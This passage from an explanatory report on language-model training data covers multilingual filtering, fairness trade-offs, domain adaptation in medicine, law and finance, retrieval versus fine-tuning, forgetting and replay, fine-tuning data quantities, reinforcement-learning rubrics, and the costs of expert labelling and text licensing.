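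Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *FineWeb2* by basing the filtering rules on statistics for each language. The stop-word rule, for example, needs a different list and threshold in Turkish, where word endings often express what English expresses with separate words. The resulting corpus holds 5 billion documents in more than 1,000 languages, and models trained on it did better than models trained on earlier multilingual collections. Filtering one language carefully takes nothing away from the others, so this remedy harms other groups the least of all those discussed here. However, it can't make up for a lack of written text in a language.

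### When fairness measures conflict

The best mix of training text depends on the aim. In the table above, giving the smaller language 3.3% of the text produces the lowest average loss. Equalizing loss between the two languages requires giving the smaller one 50%, which makes 99% of users slightly worse off. A developer could even minimize the gap between groups by making the larger group's results worse, so the gap is hard to interpret without each group's scores.

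Accurate proportions can conflict with equal treatment. A model that uses "she" for nine nurses in ten may match a country's employment figures and still be unfair to a male nurse. Using "he" and "she" equally often avoids assuming that a nurse is a woman, but it would be a mistake in a medical answer to treat all groups as equally likely to have a disease that is more common in one of them.

Two reasonable definitions of equal accuracy can be incompatible. Suppose a disease affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and a model correctly flags 80% of the sick people in both groups and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. Its error rates are the same for both groups, but a flag is right 67% of the time in the first group and only 47% in the second, because a smaller share of the second group is sick. Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that no imperfect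 system can equalise both kinds of accuracy when the underlying rates differ. Better training data can reduce the errors, but a hospital would still have to choose which kind of equality it wants.

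## How much does text from a specialised field add?

Training on text from a specialised field helps most when that text is private or rare on the web. A strong general model has usually learned much of a field's widely available knowledge already, so more training on the same material often adds little. Medicine has both kinds of text, because doctors publish millions of research articles but also write patient records that few people outside a hospital see.

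### What a domain gap consists of

A domain gap is the difference between a model's training text and the text of the field in which it is used. Part of the gap is vocabulary. A clinical note might read "Pt c/o SOB x3d, denies CP", meaning that the patient complains of three days of shortness of breath and reports no chest pain. Conventions also differ. "Denies" only records the patient's answer here, while in a newspaper it might suggest doubt. The gap also includes facts, such as drug doses, and types of document, such as discharge summaries. The hardest part to fill is unpublished practice, such as which claims a particular insurer tends to refuse.

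Text from a specialised field may not cover every kind of document used in that field. Most public medical models learned from research articles, which contain plenty of medical facts and terms. But *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) points out that clinical notes differ from articles in form, content and language. A model trained on a large amount of medical text can therefore still be unfamiliar with hospital records.

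### Measuring the gap

Of the possible measures, a model's loss on text from the field takes the least compute, but it is only a rough guide because some kinds of text are hard for any model to predict. Baek, Maini and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, tried six ways to predict how much a model would gain from early training on chemistry, written music or mathematical proofs. Only one, the loss of a general model after fine-tuning on each field, put the three fields in the right order. But three fields have six possible orders, so one of six measures could easily get it right by luck.

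Tests written by experts are closer to what users need. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, has lawyers write the tasks and marking criteria for its BigLaw Bench. One task asks a model to separate statements that don't count as hearsay from hearsay that a court would still admit. Early models often confused the two, but most models now separate them correctly. According to Harvey's *Expanding BigLaw Bench* (2026), general models' scores rose from 60% in the GPT-4o generation to 90% in the GPT-5 generation.

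A model can score low on a specialised test because it lacks knowledge of the field or because it has trouble applying that knowledge. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, helps separate these causes by asking its questions in three settings: the model gets only the question, can search the law in force, or gets the sections that the court relied on. Models with downloadable parameters mostly guess at the law when they answer from memory, so they lack knowledge. But even with the right sections in the prompt, none of them reliably gives a good answer, so they also have trouble applying the law to a case.

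### How general models caught up

BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg described in 2023, was an early attempt to fill a gap in specialised training data with a company's own text. It had 50 billion parameters and a corpus of 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. It did better on financial tasks than open models of similar size. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues compared it with GPT-4 on questions about company reports. GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly, and BloombergGPT 43%. GPT-4 was probably much larger, so the result is weak evidence of the value of financial text, but it mattered to anyone choosing a model.

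Something similar happened in law. OpenAI and Harvey built a custom model with 10 billion tokens of US case law. According to OpenAI's *Harvey*, lawyers preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. Harvey (2025) reported in May that seven general models, once adapted to its product, did better on BigLaw Bench than the Harvey system it had tested the year before.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the field's text only by comparing a specialised model with the general model it was built from. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) did this for seven medical models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, from 110 combinations of format and examples, because a prompt that suits one model may handicap another. They also tested whether each difference was statistically significant. The extended study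 added more models, as well as questions about real clinical notes.

| Questions | Medical model better | No significant difference | Medical model worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, seven models | 12.1% | 49.8% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, ten models | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |

The percentages are shares of all combinations of a model and a test. When Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned both models in each pair on the test's own training questions, the medical models gained an average of 1.6% on medical knowledge and showed no significant improvement on clinical notes. The gains were most likely limited because the general models had already been trained on much of the same public research.

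Newer tests of published medical knowledge give similar results. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests how well models appraise research articles, found a significant difference in only one of the pairs it compared. On *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well ahead of every medical model. The paper still recommends medical training for small models because MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.4%. This is weak evidence because Qwen3-14B, a general model about half MedGemma's size, scored 15.4%.

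### Where specialised training still wins

The clearest success with specialised text comes from hospital records that no general model could have read. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Eric Oermann's group at NYU Langone trained models called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens of the hospital's own records and 627 billion tokens of web text. The group tested them on five predictions, such as whether a patient would return within 30 days or an insurer would refuse a claim.

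Before fine-tuning on labelled examples of each task, neither general models nor specialised models trained on hospital records did well on four of the five tasks. After fine-tuning, the specialised 1-billion-parameter Lang1 model beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size by 3.64% to 6.75% in AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. The advantage carried over to another health system, so it didn't depend only on patterns specific to the original hospital.

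Specialised text also helps small models when their original training data covers both the field and the language thinly. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web text. A language model then compared their answers with those of larger, unadapted models. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter one rose from 0.26 to 0.46, close to parity. Some of that gain may come from better German rather than better medical knowledge, and no doctors checked the answers. An earlier study of the same approach, *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026), found that adapted models also mixed languages and wrote longer answers.

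Specialised training can help larger models as well as small ones. *The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (2025) further trained models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text. According to a summary by Doll and colleagues, the specialised models did better than general ones given the same computation, and the advantage grew with size. The comparison measured how well models predicted exam answers, and a model can improve on this measure without changing which answers it picks.

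The largest recent test is Thomson, a legal model that the information company Thomson Reuters launched in August 2026. *Custom Models for Law, News, and Finance* reports that the company took an open Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and trained it further on its own legal, tax and news content. *Thomson Reuters launches proprietary AI model for legal work* (Gillin, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, Thomson was broadly competitive with leading models when all of them could use only the web. Its results became equal or slightly better once it could use the company's databases. For a large model in a well-documented field, then, 175 years of private material gave at most a small lead.

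### Supplying documents instead of training

The simplest way to fill a gap in a model's knowledge is to put the relevant documents in the prompt. When there are too many, a search program adds only the passages that best match the question, which is called retrieval. An organisation can then correct a dosage guideline by replacing one file.

For specific facts, retrieval, which gives the model relevant text along with the question, works much better than training on the same text. Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on events that happened after its training. The original model answered 48% of multiple-choice questions correctly. Further training on articles about the events raised this to 50%, and adding ten paraphrases of each article raised it to 59%. With retrieval and no further training, the model answered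 88% correctly.

Retrieval fails if the model doesn't search, searches badly or can't use what it finds. In *NitiBench+*, four open models, including one trained specifically for Thai law, never called the search tool. Harvey's co-founder Winston Weinberg told OpenAI that retrieval could answer very simple questions but wasn't much use for finding cases to support an argument. Retrieval also can't supply a pattern spread over 600,000 patient records, which is why Lang1 needed training.

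Retrieved text adds computation to every question. Reading 10,000 extra tokens takes an 8-billion-parameter model about 2 × 8 billion × 10,000 = 1.6 × 10^14 FLOPs. About 3 million such questions would use as much computation as training that model on 10 billion tokens of field text.

### Continued pretraining and forgetting

Continued pretraining on text from a specialised field changes some parameters that held other knowledge, so the model's loss on general text rises. Researchers call this forgetting. The usual remedy is replay, or mixing general text into the new training text. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found that replay significantly reduced forgetting even when old text made up only 1% of the mix, though a switch from English to German needed more replay than a switch between English corpora.

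Forgetting can also be negligible without any steps to prevent it. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on 400 million tokens of US company filings. Loss on the filings fell, and loss on general text stayed the same. Filings are fairly close to ordinary formal English, and 400 million tokens is a small amount.

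*Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) fitted a formula for the rise in general loss:

forgetting = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

D is the amount of field text, N is the number of parameters and p is the share of general text in the mix. More field text causes more forgetting, and a larger model forgets less. For academic papers, the fitted values include α = 0.74 and B = 544. With 1% replay, the bracket 1 + B × p is 6.44, which reduces the main term to about a quarter of its value without replay. With 5% replay, the main term falls to about a twelfth. The average prediction error across fields was 0.49%, so the law fits the models used to derive it well. It predicts only how much a model forgets, and a developer also wants to know which mix teaches the field best.

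Replay, which mixes general text into the later stage of training, can also help a model learn the specialised material. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models with 150 million parameters on general text and then on 4 million tokens of maths, code or instructions. Adding general text to the later stage lowered the loss on the new material as much as training on 1.09 to 1.87 times as much of that material would have. General text seems to slow the memorising of a small dataset. With 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and Basque question answering by 2%.

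The timing of the new text mattered more than replay. Developers normally shrink parameter updates towards zero at the end of pretraining, and anyone who adapts the finished model has to make them larger again. When Kotha and Liang introduced the field text while the updates were first shrinking, the model gained as much as it would have from 2.8 to 9.9 times as much field text. They recommend that developers release a version of each model from before the updates start to shrink.

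*Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) notes that the best ratio of specialised to general text can change with model size, training budget and how often the field's text repeats. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model trained on 20% legal text and 80% general text to preserve its general abilities. If the share of specialised text is below the threshold that Gu and colleagues found, a model may learn almost none of the field's facts.

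The amount of training needed depends on the goal. In the German experiment, answer preferences reached 90% of their total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on medical exam questions took 3.5 billion. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but clarity scores also improved sooner than scores for factual accuracy. A model can therefore sound like a doctor before it has learned much more medicine, so a developer who stops training when the answers read well may stop too early.

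### Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

A field's facts can be turned into questions and answers for fine-tuning. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when those facts are new to the model. They asked Google's PaLM 2 thousands of questions in several ways and sorted the facts by how reliably it answered correctly. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of new facts.

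The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than ones it already knew. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it had previously answered correctly. In the team's fitted formula, learning a dataset of only known facts raised test accuracy by about 7 points, while learning one of only unknown facts lowered it by about 8. One explanation is that training on unknown facts teaches a model to answer whether or not it has the fact stored. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts.

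Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) later found that facts need not be completely new to cause trouble. Llama 2 and Mistral models fine-tuned on true but little-known facts were 5% to 10% less accurate than models fine-tuned on well-known ones. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats forgetting as part of the explanation and gives a formula for it. These experiments used short questions and answers, each stating an isolated fact. They don't rule out teaching facts through continued pretraining, where a fact can appear in many documents and wordings. But for a few thousand new facts, retrieval is safer and more accurate.

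### Including the field from the start

Baek and colleagues tested the opposite approach of mixing field text into pretraining from the start. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, with up to 5% coming from a 300-million-token collection of chemistry, music or proofs. They then fine-tuned every model on the same collection. At 5%, pretraining went through the collection 33 times before fine-tuning began.

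Including specialised text in pretraining, rather than only in fine-tuning, lowered the final loss by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with this early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model trained on proofs only in fine-tuning. On chemistry, which is closer to ordinary web text, early exposure closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes. Fine-tuning alone began to overfit after about five epochs, while specialised text spread thinly through general text could be repeated dozens of times without overfitting. Adding replay to fine-tuning didn't make up the difference.

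The best share falls as training gets longer, because the repeats add up. The team describes the loss on unseen field text as:

L = A × T^(−a) + C + G × T^g

T is the total number of training tokens. The first two terms give the loss on the field text in the training set, which keeps falling. The last term is the extra loss on unseen field text, which grows as the model memorises the training text. All the constants except A depend on the field's share of the mix. Fitted to runs with shares of up to 5%, the formula correctly predicted that a 10% share would start to overfit at around 70 billion tokens and that a 2% share would overtake a 5% share at around 280 billion. Both predictions were for music and one size of model, so a developer in another field would need to run small trials first.

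When there were only 30 million tokens of music, adding them in the last tenth of pretraining worked better, and 3 million were too few even for that. The team has an interest in this conclusion because it works for DatologyAI, which sells data preparation for training. The main obstacle to adding specialised text during pretraining is that most organisations adapt a model someone else has already pretrained.

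### What the training costs

Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 10 billion = 4.8 × 10^20 FLOPs, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, can perform about 989 trillion FLOPs a second. If training achieves 40% of that rate, it takes about 337 GPU-hours, or 42 hours on a machine with eight H100s.

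H100 rental prices vary with the contract. The hourly price on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. For rental without a long commitment, *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a median of $3.39 and a top price of about $12.29. Amazon charges $5.97 for capacity reserved in advance, according to an October 2026 update to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

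| Type of rental | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract | $2.35 | $790 |
| Median without commitment | $3.39 | $1,140 |
| Amazon, reserved in advance | $5.97 | $2,010 |
| Most expensive without commitment | $12.29 | $4,140 |

Making half the mix general text would double these figures. Without that general text, ten trial runs of the same size would bring the total to about $12,500 at the median price. Pretraining the same model from scratch on 20 trillion tokens would take 2,000 times as much computation as one such run and cost about $2.3 million. Training a small specialised model from scratch can cost much less. One pass over Lang1's 707 billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model would take about 3,000 GPU-hours and cost around $10,000.

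Obtaining the text usually costs more than a training run of this size. Ten billion tokens is about 7.5 billion words, or 15 million pages of 500 words. If licensing, scanning and checking cost one cent a page, the bill would be $150,000, about 130 times the median price of the computation, and labels for fine-tuning would cost extra. Even a hospital that owns its records has to pay staff to extract them, protect patients' privacy and get permission to use them.

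Thomson Reuters already owned its text too, but most of its spending went on work other than the final training run. Gillin reports that the company spent about $40 million on people and computing over two years, and about $450,000 on the final run. The $40 million includes earlier experiments, so not all of it went on preparing data. Hundreds of experts helped to set training goals, write example questions and judge answers. The company has so far used only about 10% of its material.

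Some fields have more public text. *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026) used a public collection of 8.3 million US court opinions, which holds 13 billion words, more than the worked example requires. Training on those opinions costs little more than the computation, but the developers of general models can use them too.

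## How much fine-tuning data is needed, and what does it cost?

A few hundred to a few thousand good examples are usually enough to fine-tune a model for a task it can nearly do already. When the model lacks the underlying ability, more examples improve it only slowly. The cost depends mainly on who labels the examples. Having three experts label each of 5,000 examples can cost up to $650,000, thousands of times the cost of the computation for fine-tuning on them.

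### What a thousand examples can do

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*LIMA*, 2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and drew 50 from an existing collection. On 300 test prompts, human raters generally preferred this model to Alpaca, the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. The raters judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

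The team explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. LIMA could hold a conversation without having trained on any example conversations, and adding just 30 made it much better.

Two years later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to reasoning in *s1*. They collected 59,000 questions, mostly in maths and science, and had a Gemini model write out its reasoning and answer for each. They then removed questions that either of two smaller models could already solve, and picked 1,000 of the rest from 50 subjects, favouring questions with long reasoning. The table shows how a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did after fine-tuning on different selections. AIME is a competition for strong American high school students,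 MATH500 contains easier competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 from evenly mixed subjects | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

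Training on the 1,000 chosen examples worked about as well as training on the full set and took 7 GPU-hours instead of 394. But AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between the models trained on chosen and random examples is just four problems.

A grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the chosen set correct. The model apparently learned to work through a problem at length and check its steps, which wrong solutions can also show. Muennighoff and colleagues think pretraining had already exposed the model to plenty of reasoning, and that fine-tuning merely activated the ability. *LIMO* (2025) reports a similar result, a score of 57.1% on AIME after fine-tuning on 817 examples.

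Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, found further support for this explanation. They sorted the 2024 AIME problems into four levels of difficulty and fine-tuned the same Qwen model on different sets of solutions. On medium problems, accuracy rose from about 10% to about 90% after training on at least 500 long solutions. The subject of those solutions made no difference (training on algebra alone worked as well as training on a mixture of subjects), so the model can't have been learning the mathematics of each problem type from the examples.

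*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by defining it in terms of the length of the program needed to get good performance from a given model. A pretrained model can perform well, but the program needed is typically megabytes or gigabytes long. After fine-tuning and the later training stages, a far shorter program is enough. LIMA's 750,000 training tokens amount to about 3 megabytes of text, which is near the bottom of the range for pretrained models.

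### Where a thousand examples are too few

LIMA's tests mostly rewarded clear, helpful writing. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data, and it got 14.7% of school maths problems right. The same model fine-tuned on 1,000 maths examples got 46.5%. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling up to the full 7,500. All three did this work at Scale AI, which sells labelled data and so benefits from the conclusion that developers need more, but the maths scores are easy to check.

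Hard problems also need more data. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, models fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples solved hard AIME problems about 25% of the time. Accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples and levelled off at about 65%, even for a model trained on a million examples. These problems take many steps, and the chance of getting every step right falls quickly as the number of steps grows. A model that gets each of five independent steps right 90% of the time solves 59% of problems, and one that does so 95% of the time solves 77%. Models that had gone through reinforcement learning or could run code did better than 65%. None of the models tested, which date from early 2025, could reliably solve the hardest problems, but much stronger models have appeared since.

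*OpenThoughts* (2025) also found that scores in maths, code and science kept rising as the training set grew roughly another tenfold beyond 31,600 examples. A thousand examples can therefore get a model to reason at length, but making that reasoning reliable takes far more. When a model needs facts that are new to it, retrieval usually works better than fine-tuning, as the previous section explained.

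### A scaling law for fine-tuning

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fitted a formula to models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned for translation and summarisation:

L = A / (N^α × D^β) + E

L is the loss on the task, N the number of parameters and D the number of fine-tuning examples. Unlike the Chinchilla formula, this one multiplies the effects of model size and data, so a larger model benefits more from the same examples. For English-German translation with all parameters fine-tuned, the fitted values are A = 120,000, α = 0.52, β = 0.15 and E = 0.75.

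| Parameters | 100,000 examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| 8 billion | 0.90 | 0.86 |

By this formula, doubling the number of examples removes about 10% of the loss above E, and doubling the model's size removes about 30%. Matching the gain from doubling the model's size would take 11 times as many examples. A developer who pays for labels may well spend less by using a bigger base model. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest, benefits less from extra data (β = 0.081) but suits datasets of a few thousand examples.

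The constants vary a lot between tasks, and the smallest dataset in these experiments had 8,000 examples, more than many specialised projects will ever have. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks, including legal and medical ones, with 50 to 5,000 examples each. On some tasks, accuracy improved with just 50 examples. On others, it barely changed until the dataset reached a certain size, then rose sharply. On most, it levelled off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. The model's accuracy before fine-tuning didn't reliably predict how many examples a task would need.

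The two researchers also worked out how to estimate the number from only 32 labelled examples. They pick examples on which the model is unsure and calculate how each one would change the parameters. If the changes point in similar directions, learning from one example helps with the others, and the task should need few. From this they predict a score A between 0 and 1, and then a curve:

share of possible gain = x^((1 − A)/A), where x = log n / log 5,000

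Reaching 90% of the possible gain takes about 270 examples when A = 0.8 and about 2,100 when A = 0.5. The average error in A was 0.086, enough to raise the number needed from 270 to about 700 if the true A is 0.714 instead of 0.8. A developer can use the method to judge whether to plan for hundreds of examples or thousands, but a pilot with 200 or 300 real labels would still be sensible before ordering the rest.

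### Choosing examples instead of adding them

Choosing a subset of an existing dataset costs much less than labelling new examples, and fine-tuning on that subset can work better than using the whole dataset. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on a chosen 10% of a dataset did better on nearly every test than models fine-tuned on all of it.

Many selection methods do worse on larger collections, though. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested seven methods on two pool sizes, and four did worse with the larger pool of 5.8 million examples. When methods chose 10,000 examples from that pool for each of seven tasks, random choice gave an average score of 40.7. Choosing the examples that the model predicted worst gave 30.4, probably because many were garbled or odd. The best method, which gave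 50.5, takes a few dozen or a few hundred examples of the target task and finds the candidates that produce the most similar internal activity in the model.

Sometimes the best choice is not to fine-tune at all. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (2026) reports results for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a collection of worked solutions or on subsets of it. On a test of questions in several languages, the score rose from 42.0 without fine-tuning to 47.5 with the whole collection and 62.6 with the best subset. On MMLU, the score fell from 56.2 without fine-tuning to 55.6 with the best subset and 53.3 with the whole collection. The order was the same on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Comparing the best subset only with the whole collection would show an improvement on all three tests and hide the drop from the original model on two of them.

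### Tasks and rubrics for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own attempts, so experts spend their time writing problems, tests and grading criteria instead of answers. For work on a computer, developers also build environments, which are practice copies of software where a model can act and a program can check the outcome.

The tasks must be of the right difficulty, since a model learns only from groups of attempts with mixed scores. If it solves a task with probability p and makes eight attempts, the chance of a mixed result is:

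1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8

A task that the model solves half the time has a 99% chance of being useful in a given pass, but a task it solves 1% of the time has only an 8% chance. A set of 5,000 tasks at that 1% solve rate would therefore yield about 400 useful ones per pass.

When no program can check an answer, a rubric can be used to score it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes rubrics of 7 to 20 items for medical and scientific questions, with each item marked as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. One way to score an answer is to give each item a weight, add up the weights of the items the answer satisfies, and divide by the total weight. Rubrics from human experts were scarce, so OpenAI models wrote these from reference answers. Such a rubric can only be as good as the reference answer, and a model trained on it may learn to satisfy the listed items while missing something a doctor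 would notice.

The best-documented set of rubrics written by human experts is OpenAI's *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a test of medical conversations. 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote its 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations. If writing and checking each criterion took ten minutes at $150 an hour, the physicians' time alone would cost about $1.2 million.

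### What goes into the price

The cost of a labelled dataset can be estimated with this formula:

cost = F + (n × k × t × w / (1 − q) + J) × (1 + h)

Here n is the number of examples, k the number of experts who label each one, t the hours per label and w the hourly pay. q is the share of work that fails checks and has to be redone. J is the cost of adjudication, in which a senior expert settles disagreements, and h is overhead such as recruiting, software and management. F covers finding or licensing source material, removing personal data and writing guidelines, all of which come before labelling.

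Suppose three experts each spend 20 minutes on each of 5,000 examples, at $100 an hour. That is 5,000 hours of work, or $500,000. Overhead of 30% raises the total to $650,000, or $130 per example, with nothing included for F, q or J.

A fuller budget comes to $817,000, even if the source material is free. Labelling costs $556,000 if 10% of the work has to be redone. Adjudication adds $50,000 if a senior expert at $200 an hour spends 15 minutes on each of the 20% of examples where the labellers disagree. Overhead brings the total for labelling and adjudication to $787,000. Removing personal data adds $20,000, at six minutes per document and $40 an hour, and 100 hours of expert time for the guidelines adds $10,000.

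The number of examples, experts per example, minutes per label and hourly pay multiply one another, so they matter far more than the rest. These are the effects of changing one assumption in the simple budget:

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | $650,000 |
| 1,000 examples | $130,000 |
| One expert per example | $217,000 |
| Five minutes per label | $163,000 |
| $24 an hour | $156,000 |
| $300 an hour | $1,950,000 |
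| 50% overhead | $750,000 |

Paying three experts to label each example is often a poor use of money. Suppose each expert answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right 89.6% of the time. 5,000 examples with three labels each are equivalent to about 3,100 clean ones, by the formula given earlier for randomly flipped labels, D × (1 − 2η)². The same money could buy single labels for 15,000 examples, equivalent to 5,400 clean ones.

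This works only if unlabelled examples are cheap and the mistakes are random. If all the experts misread the same guideline, neither approach corrects the error. Single labels are also less suitable for test sets, because a developer needs to trust each answer in them. A sensible plan is to buy several labels for each example in the test set and in a sample of the training set, and one label for each of the rest.

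### What experts earn

Advertised pay for labelling varies widely between platforms. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job boards, lists each platform's median rate for law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, these medians ranged from $24 to $300 an hour. Some of the gap must come from differences in the work, since the category combines several professions.

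Specialists with scarce expertise are paid the most. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that civil rights attorneys are paid $400 an hour, and EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* gives that figure as the maximum. It also mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, offers a mineral exploration geophysicist $80 to $90 an hour, according to AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* lists $50 to $60 for people with a degree and two or three years' experience in any field.

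Firms advertise these rates to workers. Some experts accept less, and the laboratory pays more than the advertised rate because the recruiting firm takes a share. The $100 an hour in the worked budget is a reasonable middle figure for a professional, but a surgeon in a particular specialty could cost several times as much.

### What laboratories spend

The large laboratories publish little about their spending on human data. In September 2025, *The Information* reported that OpenAI expected to spend about $1 billion that year on human experts and training environments, rising to $8 billion in 2030. It also reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Neither company has confirmed these reported plans in detail.

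The labelling firms' revenues and payments to contractors suggest a similar scale. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024, and Scale AI $870 million. Mercor said in October 2025 that it was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year.

### Licences and settlements

Source text has no standard price. In the 2024 filing for its stock market listing, Reddit reported data licences worth $203 million in total over two to three years, one of the few audited figures available. Amazon agreed in 2025 to pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, according to *The Wall Street Journal*.

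The price of using books as training data varies widely. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese trade-press article about AI companies buying up old books, cites a publishing executive who says that AI companies offer about $10 a book for a permanent training licence. In 2024, HarperCollins offered its authors a three-year deal that paid $5,000 per title, split between author and publisher. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, which a judge gave final approval in July 2026, works out at about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, but it compensated for pirated copies and didn't buy a licence.

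Developers can also get text by buying printed books and scanning them. TMTPost reports that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars in a year on millions of books, cut off their spines and scanned them. A US judge ruled in 2025 that this was fair use because the company had bought the copies. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and publishers have since brought more cases.

Publishers are also starting to license different uses of text separately. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that lets AI research tools search selected books but not train on them. It also describes a trial system that lets websites quote crawlers a price. A company that wants to fine-tune on licensed documents therefore needs to check that its licence covers training.

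### What if the writers were paid?

Most people whose writing is used as training text are not paid for it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 models from scratch. It assumes a typing speed of 30 words a minute, with no time for thought, and pay of $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about a fifth of a cent per word. At that rate, and at three words to every four tokens, the 20 trillion training tokens of Nemotron 3 Ultra would cost $32 billion.

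One paper's summary puts the cost of producing the training text at 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training the model, although the paper's figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 6,000 times. For three of the ten companies examined, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue. These estimates price the text as typing, and real writing costs far more. The same method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, while its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce.

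This is the cost of replacing the text. A fair price for using it could be much lower, because the text already exists, its authors had other reasons to write it, and a licence leaves them free to sell it again. The table applies the different prices to a 70,000-word book and to 10 billion tokens, the amount in the previous section's training example.

| Basis | One book | 10 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
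| Licence offers reported by TMTPost | $10 | $1.1 million |
| Replacement cost by Kandpal and Raffel's method | $150 | $16 million |
| Anthropic settlement | $3,000 | $320 million |
| HarperCollins deal | $5,000 | $540 million |

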